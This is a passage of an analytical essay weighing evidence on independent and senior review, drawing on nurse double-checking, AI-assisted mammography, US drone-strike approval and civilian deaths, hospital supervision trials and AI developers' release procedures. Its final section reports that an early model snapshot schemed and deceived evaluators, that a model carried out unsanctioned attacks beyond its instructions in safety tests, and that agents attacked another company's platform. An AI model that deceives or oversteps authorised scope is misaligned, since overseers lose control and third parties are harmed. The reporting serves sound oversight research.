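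The largest set of direct observations comes from a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts.

The hospital's policy required the second nurse to check without hearing the first nurse's answers. Hospitals call this an independent check, but "unprompted" is more accurate because both nurses read the same chart. Of the 3,563 doses that required an unprompted check, only 36 (1%) received one. For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse told the other something she was supposed to check for herself, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

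The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 per 100 for the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and settings, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nearly all the checks were prompted, and the researchers found no clear benefit from these, although they could not rule out a moderate benefit. They had too few unprompted checks to judge those. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

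Results were better when the check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and made 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the rest. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check, with an interval from 5% to 46% lower. A second look may help more when a nurse asks for it because she is unsure. But the nurses who asked were also less likely to be doing two things at once, and the adjustment may not have accounted for every such difference.

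Randomised trials avoid that problem. One in a working clinical setting found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a statistically significant difference. Other trials used simulated patients, so researchers could plant errors and count how many the nurses found. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) did this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 told to single-check. In some pairs that double-checked, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* covered 13 studies of mixed quality and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors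 than one.

A larger simulation trial, published in March 2026, tested unprompted checks directly. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals checked sets of medicines with planted errors, each doing some sets alone and others with a partner, in random order. Nurses detected 66.3% of the errors when working alone and 77.7% when working in pairs. Pairs took about five minutes longer per set.

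A second nurse therefore does catch errors that the first one misses, even from the same material. But if two nurses each had a 66.3% chance of finding an error and erred independently, together they would find

$$1-(1-0.663)^2 \approx 0.886$$

or about 89%. The pairs achieved about half of that gain. Some errors are probably hard for everyone, so two nurses tend to miss the same ones. Nurses also seem to have relied on each other. Those with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, knowing that someone would check after them. This is the shirking that Sagan described, measured in a controlled setting.

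In the trial, double-checking helped only the more experienced nurses, who detected 82.5% of errors with it and 63.2% alone. Early-career nurses did no better with double-checking (67.0%) than alone (73.0%). The experienced nurses found somewhat fewer errors alone than the early-career nurses did, although the confidence intervals overlap. Years on a ward are not the same as rank, but these results give little support to the idea that a more senior person reads a file better.

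A senior reviewer is also more like a prompted nurse, since staff normally send her the file with a recommendation to approve it. A rule requiring independent review may not change this. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy and a flow chart, but nurses followed the unprompted procedure for only one dose in a hundred. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a completed form does not prove that the second nurse checked independently.

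These studies show how well a second nurse compares a syringe with a chart, but they provide little evidence about whether a second check catches errors caused by outdated records. The Sydney study defined an error as a departure from the order in the chart, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules. If a doctor had ordered a drug based on an outdated allergy list, giving it exactly as ordered would not normally have counted as an error.

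### Two radiologists and one image

Breast screening is a cleaner test of a second look because the image does not change and doctors later learn about many of the cancers that radiologists missed. Many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which screening with double reading found only 70% to 72% of cancers.

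In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading supported by AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings, so their readings were not independent of it.

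The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below 1.20, the highest ratio the trial had set as acceptable, which shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse. It does not show that AI-supported reading was better, so AusDoc's headline of a 12% cut overstates the result.

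Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (sensitivity). It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity), so the false-alarm rate was the same.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. This is a difference of 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered within two years otherwise. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, while others may never have caused harm, so the gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation.

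MASAI does not measure what a second radiologist adds to a first, because neither group relied on a single unaided radiologist. It suggests that software can replace the second radiologist for most examinations without a noticeable loss, and using the software cut the number of readings by 44%. The review describes a similar result from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI and radiologists read the same women's images. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

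ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. If the software's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software read the same images as the radiologists, but it used a different method and did not influence their readings.

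An image may contain signs of trouble that two experts overlook, so the second position is too strong if it means that nobody can find anything new in a shared source. The photograph in the Minab file might have been such a case, if it showed the play markings. A general, a photo analyst or a program that read it differently could then have helped.

However, there is a limit to what any reader can find. The software used in MASAI correctly classifies about half of interval cancers from the screening image. Many of the rest were presumably invisible at the time or grew later. An accurate mammogram can be out of date a year later, when only a new one will show the tumour.

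### Separating independence from rank

These cases suggest that a later reviewer's independence matters more than their rank. At Belgrade and in the Curveball affair, the official reviewers missed the problem, but people who knew something that wasn't in the file noticed it. In hospitals, a second person or program found more errors in the same material, but the gain was smaller when people relied on each other and hard to detect when one told the other what to expect.

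Inquiries into disasters give a biased picture of how often reviewers succeed, though, because there is no inquiry when a general asks a good question and cancels a strike. The hospital studies avoid this bias because they count successes as well as failures, but their second readers were mostly colleagues or software. None of this evidence shows how a senior person would have done with the same information as a junior one.

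An experiment could find out. An organisation could take old proposals whose outcome is now known, some of them sound, some with visible errors and some based on a stale record. It would randomly assign each one to a junior or a senior reviewer, and randomly choose whether the reviewer gets only the original file or also a new source, such as a recent image. That makes four groups:

| | Original file only | Original file and a new source |
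|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewer | Baseline | Effect of new information |
| Senior reviewer | Effect of rank | Effect of both |

The most useful measure would be how much more often reviewers refuse stale files than sound ones. A senior reviewer who refuses 15% of both is merely stricter. If she refuses 15% of the stale files but only 5% of the sound ones, she has noticed something in the stale files that the junior reviewers missed. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in refusals of stale files, at the 5% significance level, the organisation would need about 140 stale files in each group. Because decisions by the same person tend to be alike, it would need somewhat more than that and should spread them over many reviewers.

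A fixed file would be unfair to senior reviewers because part of the case for using them is that they know what to ask and can get an answer. Two more groups, one junior and one senior, should therefore be free to request anything from any department. If the senior reviewers asked for a new image more often, their rank would have helped by bringing in new information. If both groups asked equally often but only the senior reviewers got a reply, the organisation could give junior staff the same access instead of adding a review stage.

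The experiment should also hide the staff's recommendation from half the reviewers in each group, to measure how much it sways them. Most of the files should be sound, as they are in real work, because reviewers who expect frequent errors will look harder than usual.

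## Do errors fall when approval moves to a higher rank?

No armed force has published an experiment that randomly varies the rank of the person who approves a strike. The closest substitute is to compare error rates before and after approval moved up or down. Since 2013, US presidents have raised and lowered the approval level for some strikes several times, but they changed other rules each time. Hospitals have run randomised trials of closer senior supervision. These trials are much better evidence about rank, although the senior doctors mostly dealt with patients instead of approving files.

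### Who had to approve a US strike

The rules for drone strikes were already demanding before 2013. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the President, and any one of them could block a strike. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, with no intelligence contradicting them. In the invented example of 1,000 proposals, seven reviewers who erred independently would approve about 0.2 wrong proposals out of 20 on average, and 684 sound ones out of 980.

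The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) covered strikes and captures abroad, except in "areas of active hostilities", which in July 2016 included Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, according to the American Society of International Law. The President had to approve an agency's general plan of operations. The head of the agency could then approve a named target if the other department heads involved all agreed and the President had been told beforehand. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the President decided.

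These rules also required better information. The agency's profile of a target had to note gaps in the intelligence and any contradictory reports, and the National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment. Officials reviewed each name every year to see whether the intelligence still supported it. Except in extraordinary circumstances, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt.

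Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), agencies proposed "operating principles" for a campaign, including how far down the chain of command officers could approve strikes. The President had to approve these principles only in certain cases, such as a campaign against a group not yet approved for attack. Otherwise, a committee of officials reviewed them and the deputy heads of departments gave final agreement. The policy kept the standard of near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but allowed exceptions. The public text does not require a yearly recheck of individual targets, though the redacted passages might.

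The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, from 2022, moved approval back up, requiring the President to approve each country plan, named target and exception. It also restored the yearly review, and approval of a name lasted only until the next review. But removing a name also required the President's approval, whereas under the 2013 rules the agency head could do it. Any delay in making that correction would matter less if the agency declined to strike someone it no longer believed to be a valid target.

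In early 2025, Hegseth signed a directive giving Africa Command more freedom to decide whom to strike. Anonymous officials described it to CBS News, and Hegseth confirmed the report with the word "Correct", but the text is not public. It is unclear whether other commands received the same directive.

| Rules | Who approved the general plan | Who approved a named target | Yearly recheck of names |
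|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | President | Agency head if all department heads involved agreed, otherwise President | Yes |
| 2017 | President in listed cases, otherwise deputy department heads | The level set in the operating principles | None in the public text |
| 2022 | President | President | Yes |
| 2025, Africa Command | Not public | Commanders, with more freedom than before | Not public |

None of these changes isolates the effect of rank. When approval moved to a higher rank in 2022, the yearly recheck also returned, so fewer errors afterwards could support either the first position or the third. The rules also don't cover many strikes. The regional command typically authorises defensive strikes, which protect US or partner forces in imminent danger, without asking the White House. Counting defensive and planned strikes together would hide part of any effect the rules have.

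### Somalia after December 2017

The most usable figures come from Somalia. Shabibi compared US strikes there in the two years before and after December 2017, when the Pentagon introduced Project Maven's image-recognition software. Agencies' new operating principles were also due for approval that month, although the President could extend the deadline. The comparison is therefore fairly weak evidence about the effect of AI, and about as weak on approval levels.

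Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the independent counts. The official figures come from The Intercept (2020), which reported that Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
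| Civilian deaths, Airwars minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths accepted by Africa Command, as of February 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. A demanding approval chain can save civilians just by allowing fewer strikes, so a drop in deaths doesn't show that the chain was better at telling wrong targets from sound ones.

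The share of strikes that harmed civilians is a better measure of error, though not all such harm comes from a mistake about the target. If the shares were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, the rise was about 6 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise, so it could be due to chance. It could also understate the effect of looser approval rules, because the earlier period already included some loosening. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* reports that the Obama administration widened the authority for strikes in Somalia in 2016, a year with 19 strikes. If the two counts are comparable, about two-thirds of the 64 strikes in the earlier period were in 2017.

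In 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the requirement of near certainty. Bot Mutiny also relays that the administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used private contractors more. The looser standard would probably have increased civilian harm even if the same person had approved every strike. The new software may also have contributed. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, though the figure is not specific to Somalia.

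The official count of civilian deaths is too low to test whether errors fell. In 2019 Africa Command said its 110 strikes since April 2017 had killed more than 800 people, all of them "terrorists", before admitting the two civilian deaths, SpaceWar reported. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International had examined only five of the strikes and found 14 civilian deaths. Amnesty chose which strikes to examine, so its rate of nearly three deaths per strike cannot be applied to the rest. But its findings show that the official total could have stayed flat while the true number changed a lot. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* reports that Africa Command later admitted five deaths, while Airwars estimated up to 3,100% more.

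The effects of the 2025 directive are even harder to measure. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*, an article reposted by From the Trenches World Report, cites Africa Command's totals of 63 strikes in 2019, 124 in 2025 and 91 by 5 November 2026. These totals are consistent with commanders using their new freedom, though the campaign's aims may also have changed. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. The article also cites a Guardian investigation that found 12 civilians, eight of them children, were killed at Jamaame in November 2025. Africa Command said its review had not found that US strikes more likely than not caused the harm.

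It can be unclear who carried out a strike. *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (News, 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation that found apparent strikes by the United Arab Emirates from a base it shares with the United States. One such strike on 10 November 2026 killed two men who, a relative said, were collecting frankincense. Africa Command denied carrying it out, and nobody has claimed it. Airwars added a category for unknown international forces in August 2024, according to its *US Forces in Somalia*. Such a change can lower the US count without making civilians any safer.

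### Afghanistan and the war on Islamic State

Afghan government and international forces killed fewer civilians in Afghanistan after a senior commander tightened the rules on air strikes. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces, issued a tactical directive telling leaders at all levels to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. The United Nations mission there attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from their air strikes fell faster, from 552 to 359 to 171.

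This is perhaps the best military evidence that pressure from senior commanders can reduce harm. The number of foreign troops rose sharply over the same years, which would normally have led to more fighting and deaths. But an earlier directive had tightened the rules in late 2008, and McChrystal's took effect halfway through 2009, so the yearly totals don't show how much each directive contributed. The 2009 directive also mainly changed when troops could call for an air strike, rather than requiring a more senior officer to approve each one. This meant a sergeant could prevent an error without senior review by withdrawing from a firefight instead of bombing a house.

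A former Pentagon adviser, writing for Human Rights Watch, recalls that senior commanders in these wars came to see civilian deaths as harmful to their own operations, which led to tighter rules and better intelligence practices. The commanders therefore made a difference mostly by changing what their subordinates were trying to do. This is similar to the argument that staff prepare better when a named superior cares about the result.

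Approval moved to lower ranks in the war on Islamic State. In December 2016, the US-led Coalition allowed more officers advising Iraqi troops near the front to call in strikes without first going through a command centre in Baghdad. Airwars' minimum estimate of civilian deaths from Coalition strikes in Iraq and Syria rose from roughly 1,200 in 2016 to 3,900 in 2017.

The terrain makes this increase very hard to interpret. Airwars describes the battles for Mosul and Raqqa in 2016 and 2017 as some of the most intense urban fighting since the Second World War. A bomb that would have hit only fighters in an open field could bring down a building with families inside. In March 2017, a strike aimed at snipers in Mosul collapsed a building where civilians were sheltering, and the United States eventually accepted that the strike had killed 105 of them. The crucial missing fact was who was inside.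 An officer in Baghdad might have had more time to look for signs of civilians, but he would have needed a source that could show them.

The official and independent counts also differ widely for this campaign. The Coalition accepted 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300. These totals cover all the years of the campaign, so the gap between them is not evidence of what the change in approval did.

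### Senior doctors in hospitals

Hospitals can avoid most of these problems by randomising how much senior doctors are involved. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of this kind at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. It studied 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients' care, who supervised teams of residents, the doctors in training. According to MDedge's *Increasing inpatient attending supervision does not decrease medical errors*, each attending physician worked under both levels of supervision in random order, over a total of 44 two-week blocks and 1,259 hospital stays. Because each physician was compared with themselves, differences in ability between physicians should not affect the results.

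The attending physician joined the team's daily rounds on existing patients under increased supervision, while the residents did those rounds alone under standard supervision. According to The Hospitalist, the attending physician and the team discussed new patients at the bedside in both groups. The trial therefore tested the effect of extra senior supervision on cases a senior doctor had already seen.

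Finn and colleagues found 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with increased supervision and 107.6 with standard supervision, a 15% difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 35% fewer errors to 10% more. The trial did not show that closer supervision reduces errors, but it did not rule out a useful reduction, so The Hospitalist's conclusion that increased supervision "does not improve patient safety" is too strong.

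Closer supervision also had drawbacks. Residents felt less efficient and less able to make decisions on their own, and interns, the most junior doctors, spoke less on rounds when the attending physician was there. A junior doctor who has noticed something that isn't in the chart may be less likely to mention it in front of a senior colleague. The hospital was known for giving residents a lot of independence, so the results might differ elsewhere.

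Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, tested a form of senior review closer to a fresh examination. For a year at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, they randomly assigned blocks of seven nights to one of two staffing arrangements. In one, an intensivist, a senior specialist in intensive care, was in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and was expected to examine every new patient. In the other, residents staffed the unit and could telephone the daytime intensivists at home. An intensivist who takes a call must rely on what the resident reports, much as a senior approver relies on a file.

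Among the 1,598 patients analyzed, having an intensivist present made no clear difference to how quickly patients left the unit (rate ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.09) or to their risk of dying there (relative risk 1.07, interval 0.90 to 1.28). Results were similar for the 970 patients admitted at night, who should have benefited most. Kerlin and colleagues did not count errors, and a doctor could correct a wrong dose without changing when the patient left.

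One possible explanation, according to MDedge's *Nighttime intensivists don't improve ICU outcomes*, is that an extra doctor each evening disrupts the patient's care. Another is that the residents on the control nights were already examining the patients in person. They had to discuss each new admission within an hour with a more senior doctor, who therefore had current information from the bedside. Moving the senior doctor to the bedside may add little if a junior doctor can examine the patient and reach the senior one by phone.

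Observational studies suggest that the benefit depends on how much senior attention patients already get. Kerlin and colleagues cite a comparison in which having intensivists at night was associated with lower mortality in 22 US units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients by day. There was no such benefit in 27 units where they did, as the screening model would predict. But hospitals that pay for night specialists may also be better in other ways. Another retrospective study, *Nighttime intensivist staffing, mortality, and limits on life support*, found little evidence that night staffing affects outcomes.

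Senior doctors change some decisions when they review cases early. *Impact of senior clinical review on patient disposition from the emergency department* (White, Armstrong and Thakore, 2010) compared junior doctors' plans for their patients with the plans after a senior emergency doctor's review. Senior review reduced admissions by about 12% and inappropriate discharges by about 9%. It seems to have prevented some unnecessary admissions as well as some discharges of patients who needed a bed.

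This study was observational and had no control group, and the senior doctors' own judgement largely determined which plans counted as right. Only later outcomes, such as whether a discharged patient returned seriously ill, could confirm that a senior doctor was right to overrule a junior one.

*Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role*, which reviewed 11 articles on supervision and communication, concludes that supervisors make patients safer in part by identifying missed diagnoses and helping when trainees are uncertain. This conclusion fits the two trials if most of the benefit comes from the first discussion with a senior doctor, which both groups had in each trial.

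### Outside approval of software changes

Software teams change their products often enough for researchers to compare approval procedures across many organisations. DORA, a Google research group that studies how companies build and release software, surveyed almost 1,000 people for its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes at their workplace needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board.

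That figure overstates the case against senior review. DORA ranked teams partly on how often they release changes and how long a change takes to reach users. Waiting for a board's approval slows both, so some of the association follows from how DORA defined performance. The change failure rate, which is the share of changes that cause a fault in service or need an urgent fix, is more relevant to errors, and DORA found no evidence that it was lower with formal outside approval.

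A survey cannot show that outside approval has no effect. Respondents reported their own teams' results, and people who dislike approval boards may have been more willing to answer. Companies also tend to add a board after a serious failure. If the board then reduced an unusually high failure rate to an average one, a one-time survey would find no difference between companies with and without boards. The same could happen with targeting, because armed forces tighten approval after disasters.

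DORA's explanation is still plausible. A board outside the team typically sees a description of the change days after the programmer wrote it, while a colleague can read the code and run it. DORA recommended replacing outside approval with automated tests and peer review during development. In its 2023 report, DORA found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher software delivery performance. This is again an association, and performance includes speed, so it doesn't show that faster reviews catch more errors.

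### Examining the case or approving the file

The results look more consistent when sorted by what the senior person actually did.

| Setting | What the senior person did | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Reviewed a junior doctor's plan while the patient was still there | Fewer admissions and fewer inappropriate discharges | Observational, judged largely by the seniors |
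| Hospital ward | Joined rounds on patients a senior doctor had already discussed | 15% fewer errors, possibly by chance | Randomised trial |
| Intensive care at night | Examined patients instead of advising by telephone | No clear change in length of stay or deaths | Randomised trial |
| Software | Approved a change from outside the team | No sign of fewer failed changes | Survey |
| US strikes in Somalia | Approved plans and targets from files prepared by others | Share of strikes with civilian harm rose after approval moved down, possibly by chance | Before-and-after comparison |

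The table does not show that fresh examination always works and approving files never does, which would have favoured the third position. The trial with the clearest fresh examination, in intensive care, found no benefit, and the Somali figures lean slightly towards senior approval of files. But both arrangements in the intensive care trial had someone at the bedside, so only that person's rank changed. In Somalia, the stricter approval rules came with a stricter standard of certainty, so rank was not the only difference.

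The evidence suggests that the first experienced person to review a case often helps, especially if she can question the staff or look for herself. The evidence that adding another senior reviewer helps is much weaker. In the Minab case, senior commanders already approved the targets, so an extra approval would be more like the extra rounds in Boston than the first senior review in an emergency department.

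None of these studies separated stale information from other causes of error. Unlike a general opening a target folder, a doctor who examines a patient automatically replaces some old information. Even if senior doctors greatly reduced medical errors, that would therefore not show that a general can detect an outdated label. The weak results in hospitals also do not prove that a general cannot, since a target list may contain far more old records than a ward does.

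### Testing it on real targets

The military could settle much of this with a randomised trial during a long campaign. The trial would cover only planned targets that had already passed the usual legal and command approvals. A computer would randomly send half of them to an additional, higher-ranking officer, who could approve, refuse or ask for more information. The trial would not reduce civilians' current protection, because every target would still go through the normal checks.

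Investigators who did not know which targets had received the extra review would then assess each strike. They could not rely on the Pentagon's count. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged civilian deaths in three incidents in Yemen in 2025, all of which Airwars had referred to it. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents there.

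The main measure should be the share of strikes based on a wrong or outdated description of the target, and the second should be the share that harmed civilians. Total deaths would be a poor guide because a few strikes can account for most of them. Of the 153 deaths the Pentagon accepted in those three incidents, 148 came from strikes on a port and a detention centre. If chance put both in the same half of a trial, they would determine which half had more deaths.

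The investigators would also need to use new imagery to follow up on the targets the extra officer refused and find out how many were valid. Otherwise an officer who refused every target would appear to make no errors. Recording the date of the newest evidence in each file would show whether the extra officer caught outdated information or only other faults.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of strikes it would need. If one strike in seven harms civilians and the extra review would halve that share, a trial would need about 290 strikes in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 2025 rate of 124 strikes a year in Somalia, it would take almost five years to reach 580 strikes in total. If the review cut the share by only a quarter, each group would need about 1,340 strikes. The 2025 campaign in Yemen, with more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks, was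 large enough for the smaller trial, but a commander working at that pace is unlikely to accept random delays.

A cheaper test would use existing records. Analysts could compare proposals just under the collateral damage limit, above which a higher authority decides, with those just over it. The two groups should be alike except for who decided. Analysts would have to include refused proposals and check whether staff had lowered their estimates to stay under the limit. A cluster of estimates just below it would suggest that they had.

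Even a clear result would apply only to strikes near that limit, which would probably exclude strikes on mislabelled buildings like the Minab school. The military would need the random assignment to study errors of that kind.

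## How AI developers approve a release, and what they know when they do

Large AI developers publish their rules for approving a model, and they usually release each model with a system card, a document that describes test results and safeguards. Outsiders can therefore compare the information behind a decision with the decision itself more easily than they can for a military strike, but usually only when the developer approved the release.

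*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' safety rules and notes that new laws increasingly treat such rules as a way to hold companies to account. Like the targeting doctrine, the rules are weak evidence of what staff do in practice.

### From test results to sign-off

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do. For models that could cause severe harm, they also write a Safeguards Report on the protections. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designated deputy then decides, and may accept any remaining risk.

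The group cannot block a release, and OpenAI's leaders may decide without it. They also appoint its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say on its recommendations. Sah and Stiglitz's point about one person picking several decision-makers applies here, since a chief executive who judges risk poorly may choose advisers who do the same.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore hears about a decision mainly from the people who made it, much as NASA's top officials depended on the levels below them before the Challenger launch. But its chair, Zico Kolter, heads a university department of machine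 learning, so he should know what to ask about a test.

Accounts differ on who now prepares the file. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its model GPT-6 Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In that breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's platform during a test.

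OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still mentions the same bodies. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before it is released to the public. But the post says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, so it is unclear whether both bodies are involved for every model.

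Anthropic changed its procedure for approving releases in February 2026. Under the older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compiled a report arguing that a new model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. Anthropic (2026) presented Version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports, as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Risk Reports go further than system cards because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead.

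Risk Reports also assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Trust is an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and committed to briefing it regularly. The right to request a review may matter more than the right to approve the decision, because a review can give the Trust information that the staff did not put in the file.

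Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level of capability. The "appropriate corporate governance body" must find the case adequate before general release, but the framework does not specify who sits on that body. In September 2025, Google extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

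Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff send their assessments and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision. The executives must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which requires them to examine how the staff obtained the results as well as the results themselves. A similar check might have exposed the guesswork behind the Belgrade coordinates. The board provides general oversight, supported by internal audit.

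Under these procedures, executives with an interest in shipping normally make the release decision. Defenders of senior review want a senior reviewer who isn't responsible for the timetable. A board could fill that role, but it mostly sees what those executives send it.

### Tests of an earlier version

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than on the models it released. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models.

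That may well be true, but someone has to check it. Matching model names on the test report and release form don't prove it, much as the matching labels at Minab didn't prove what the building was. To check, an approver would need each checkpoint's identifier and a list of what changed between the checkpoints.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) gives an example of a large difference between a tested snapshot and the released model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version that May. It attributed the scheming and deception to much the same causes as early snapshots' readiness to follow harmful instructions, a fault it said it had largely fixed.

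Here the outdated test made the model look worse than the released version probably was. Refusing the release on Apollo's finding alone might have been a false rejection, but setting the finding aside meant trusting Anthropic's account of the fix. The obvious way to settle this was for Apollo to repeat its tests on the final version.

### Tests without the final safeguards

A released product is a model plus filters, monitors, tools and instructions, and a test may cover only some of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber scenarios before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5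 in a smaller set of tests. In some runs the model continued even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, which the public version had. An approver can use the 29.2% figure to see how much the safeguards have to prevent, but not to estimate how often the released product would do this.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These findings seem to conflict with the results of the cyber exercise, but both can be right because a model may behave better on everyday coding and worse in an exercise that tempts it to cheat.

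A chief executive reading a one-line summary would need to know which kind of test it came from. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo, so OpenAI had at least some outside results by release. It is not public how many of those results reached the person who signed.

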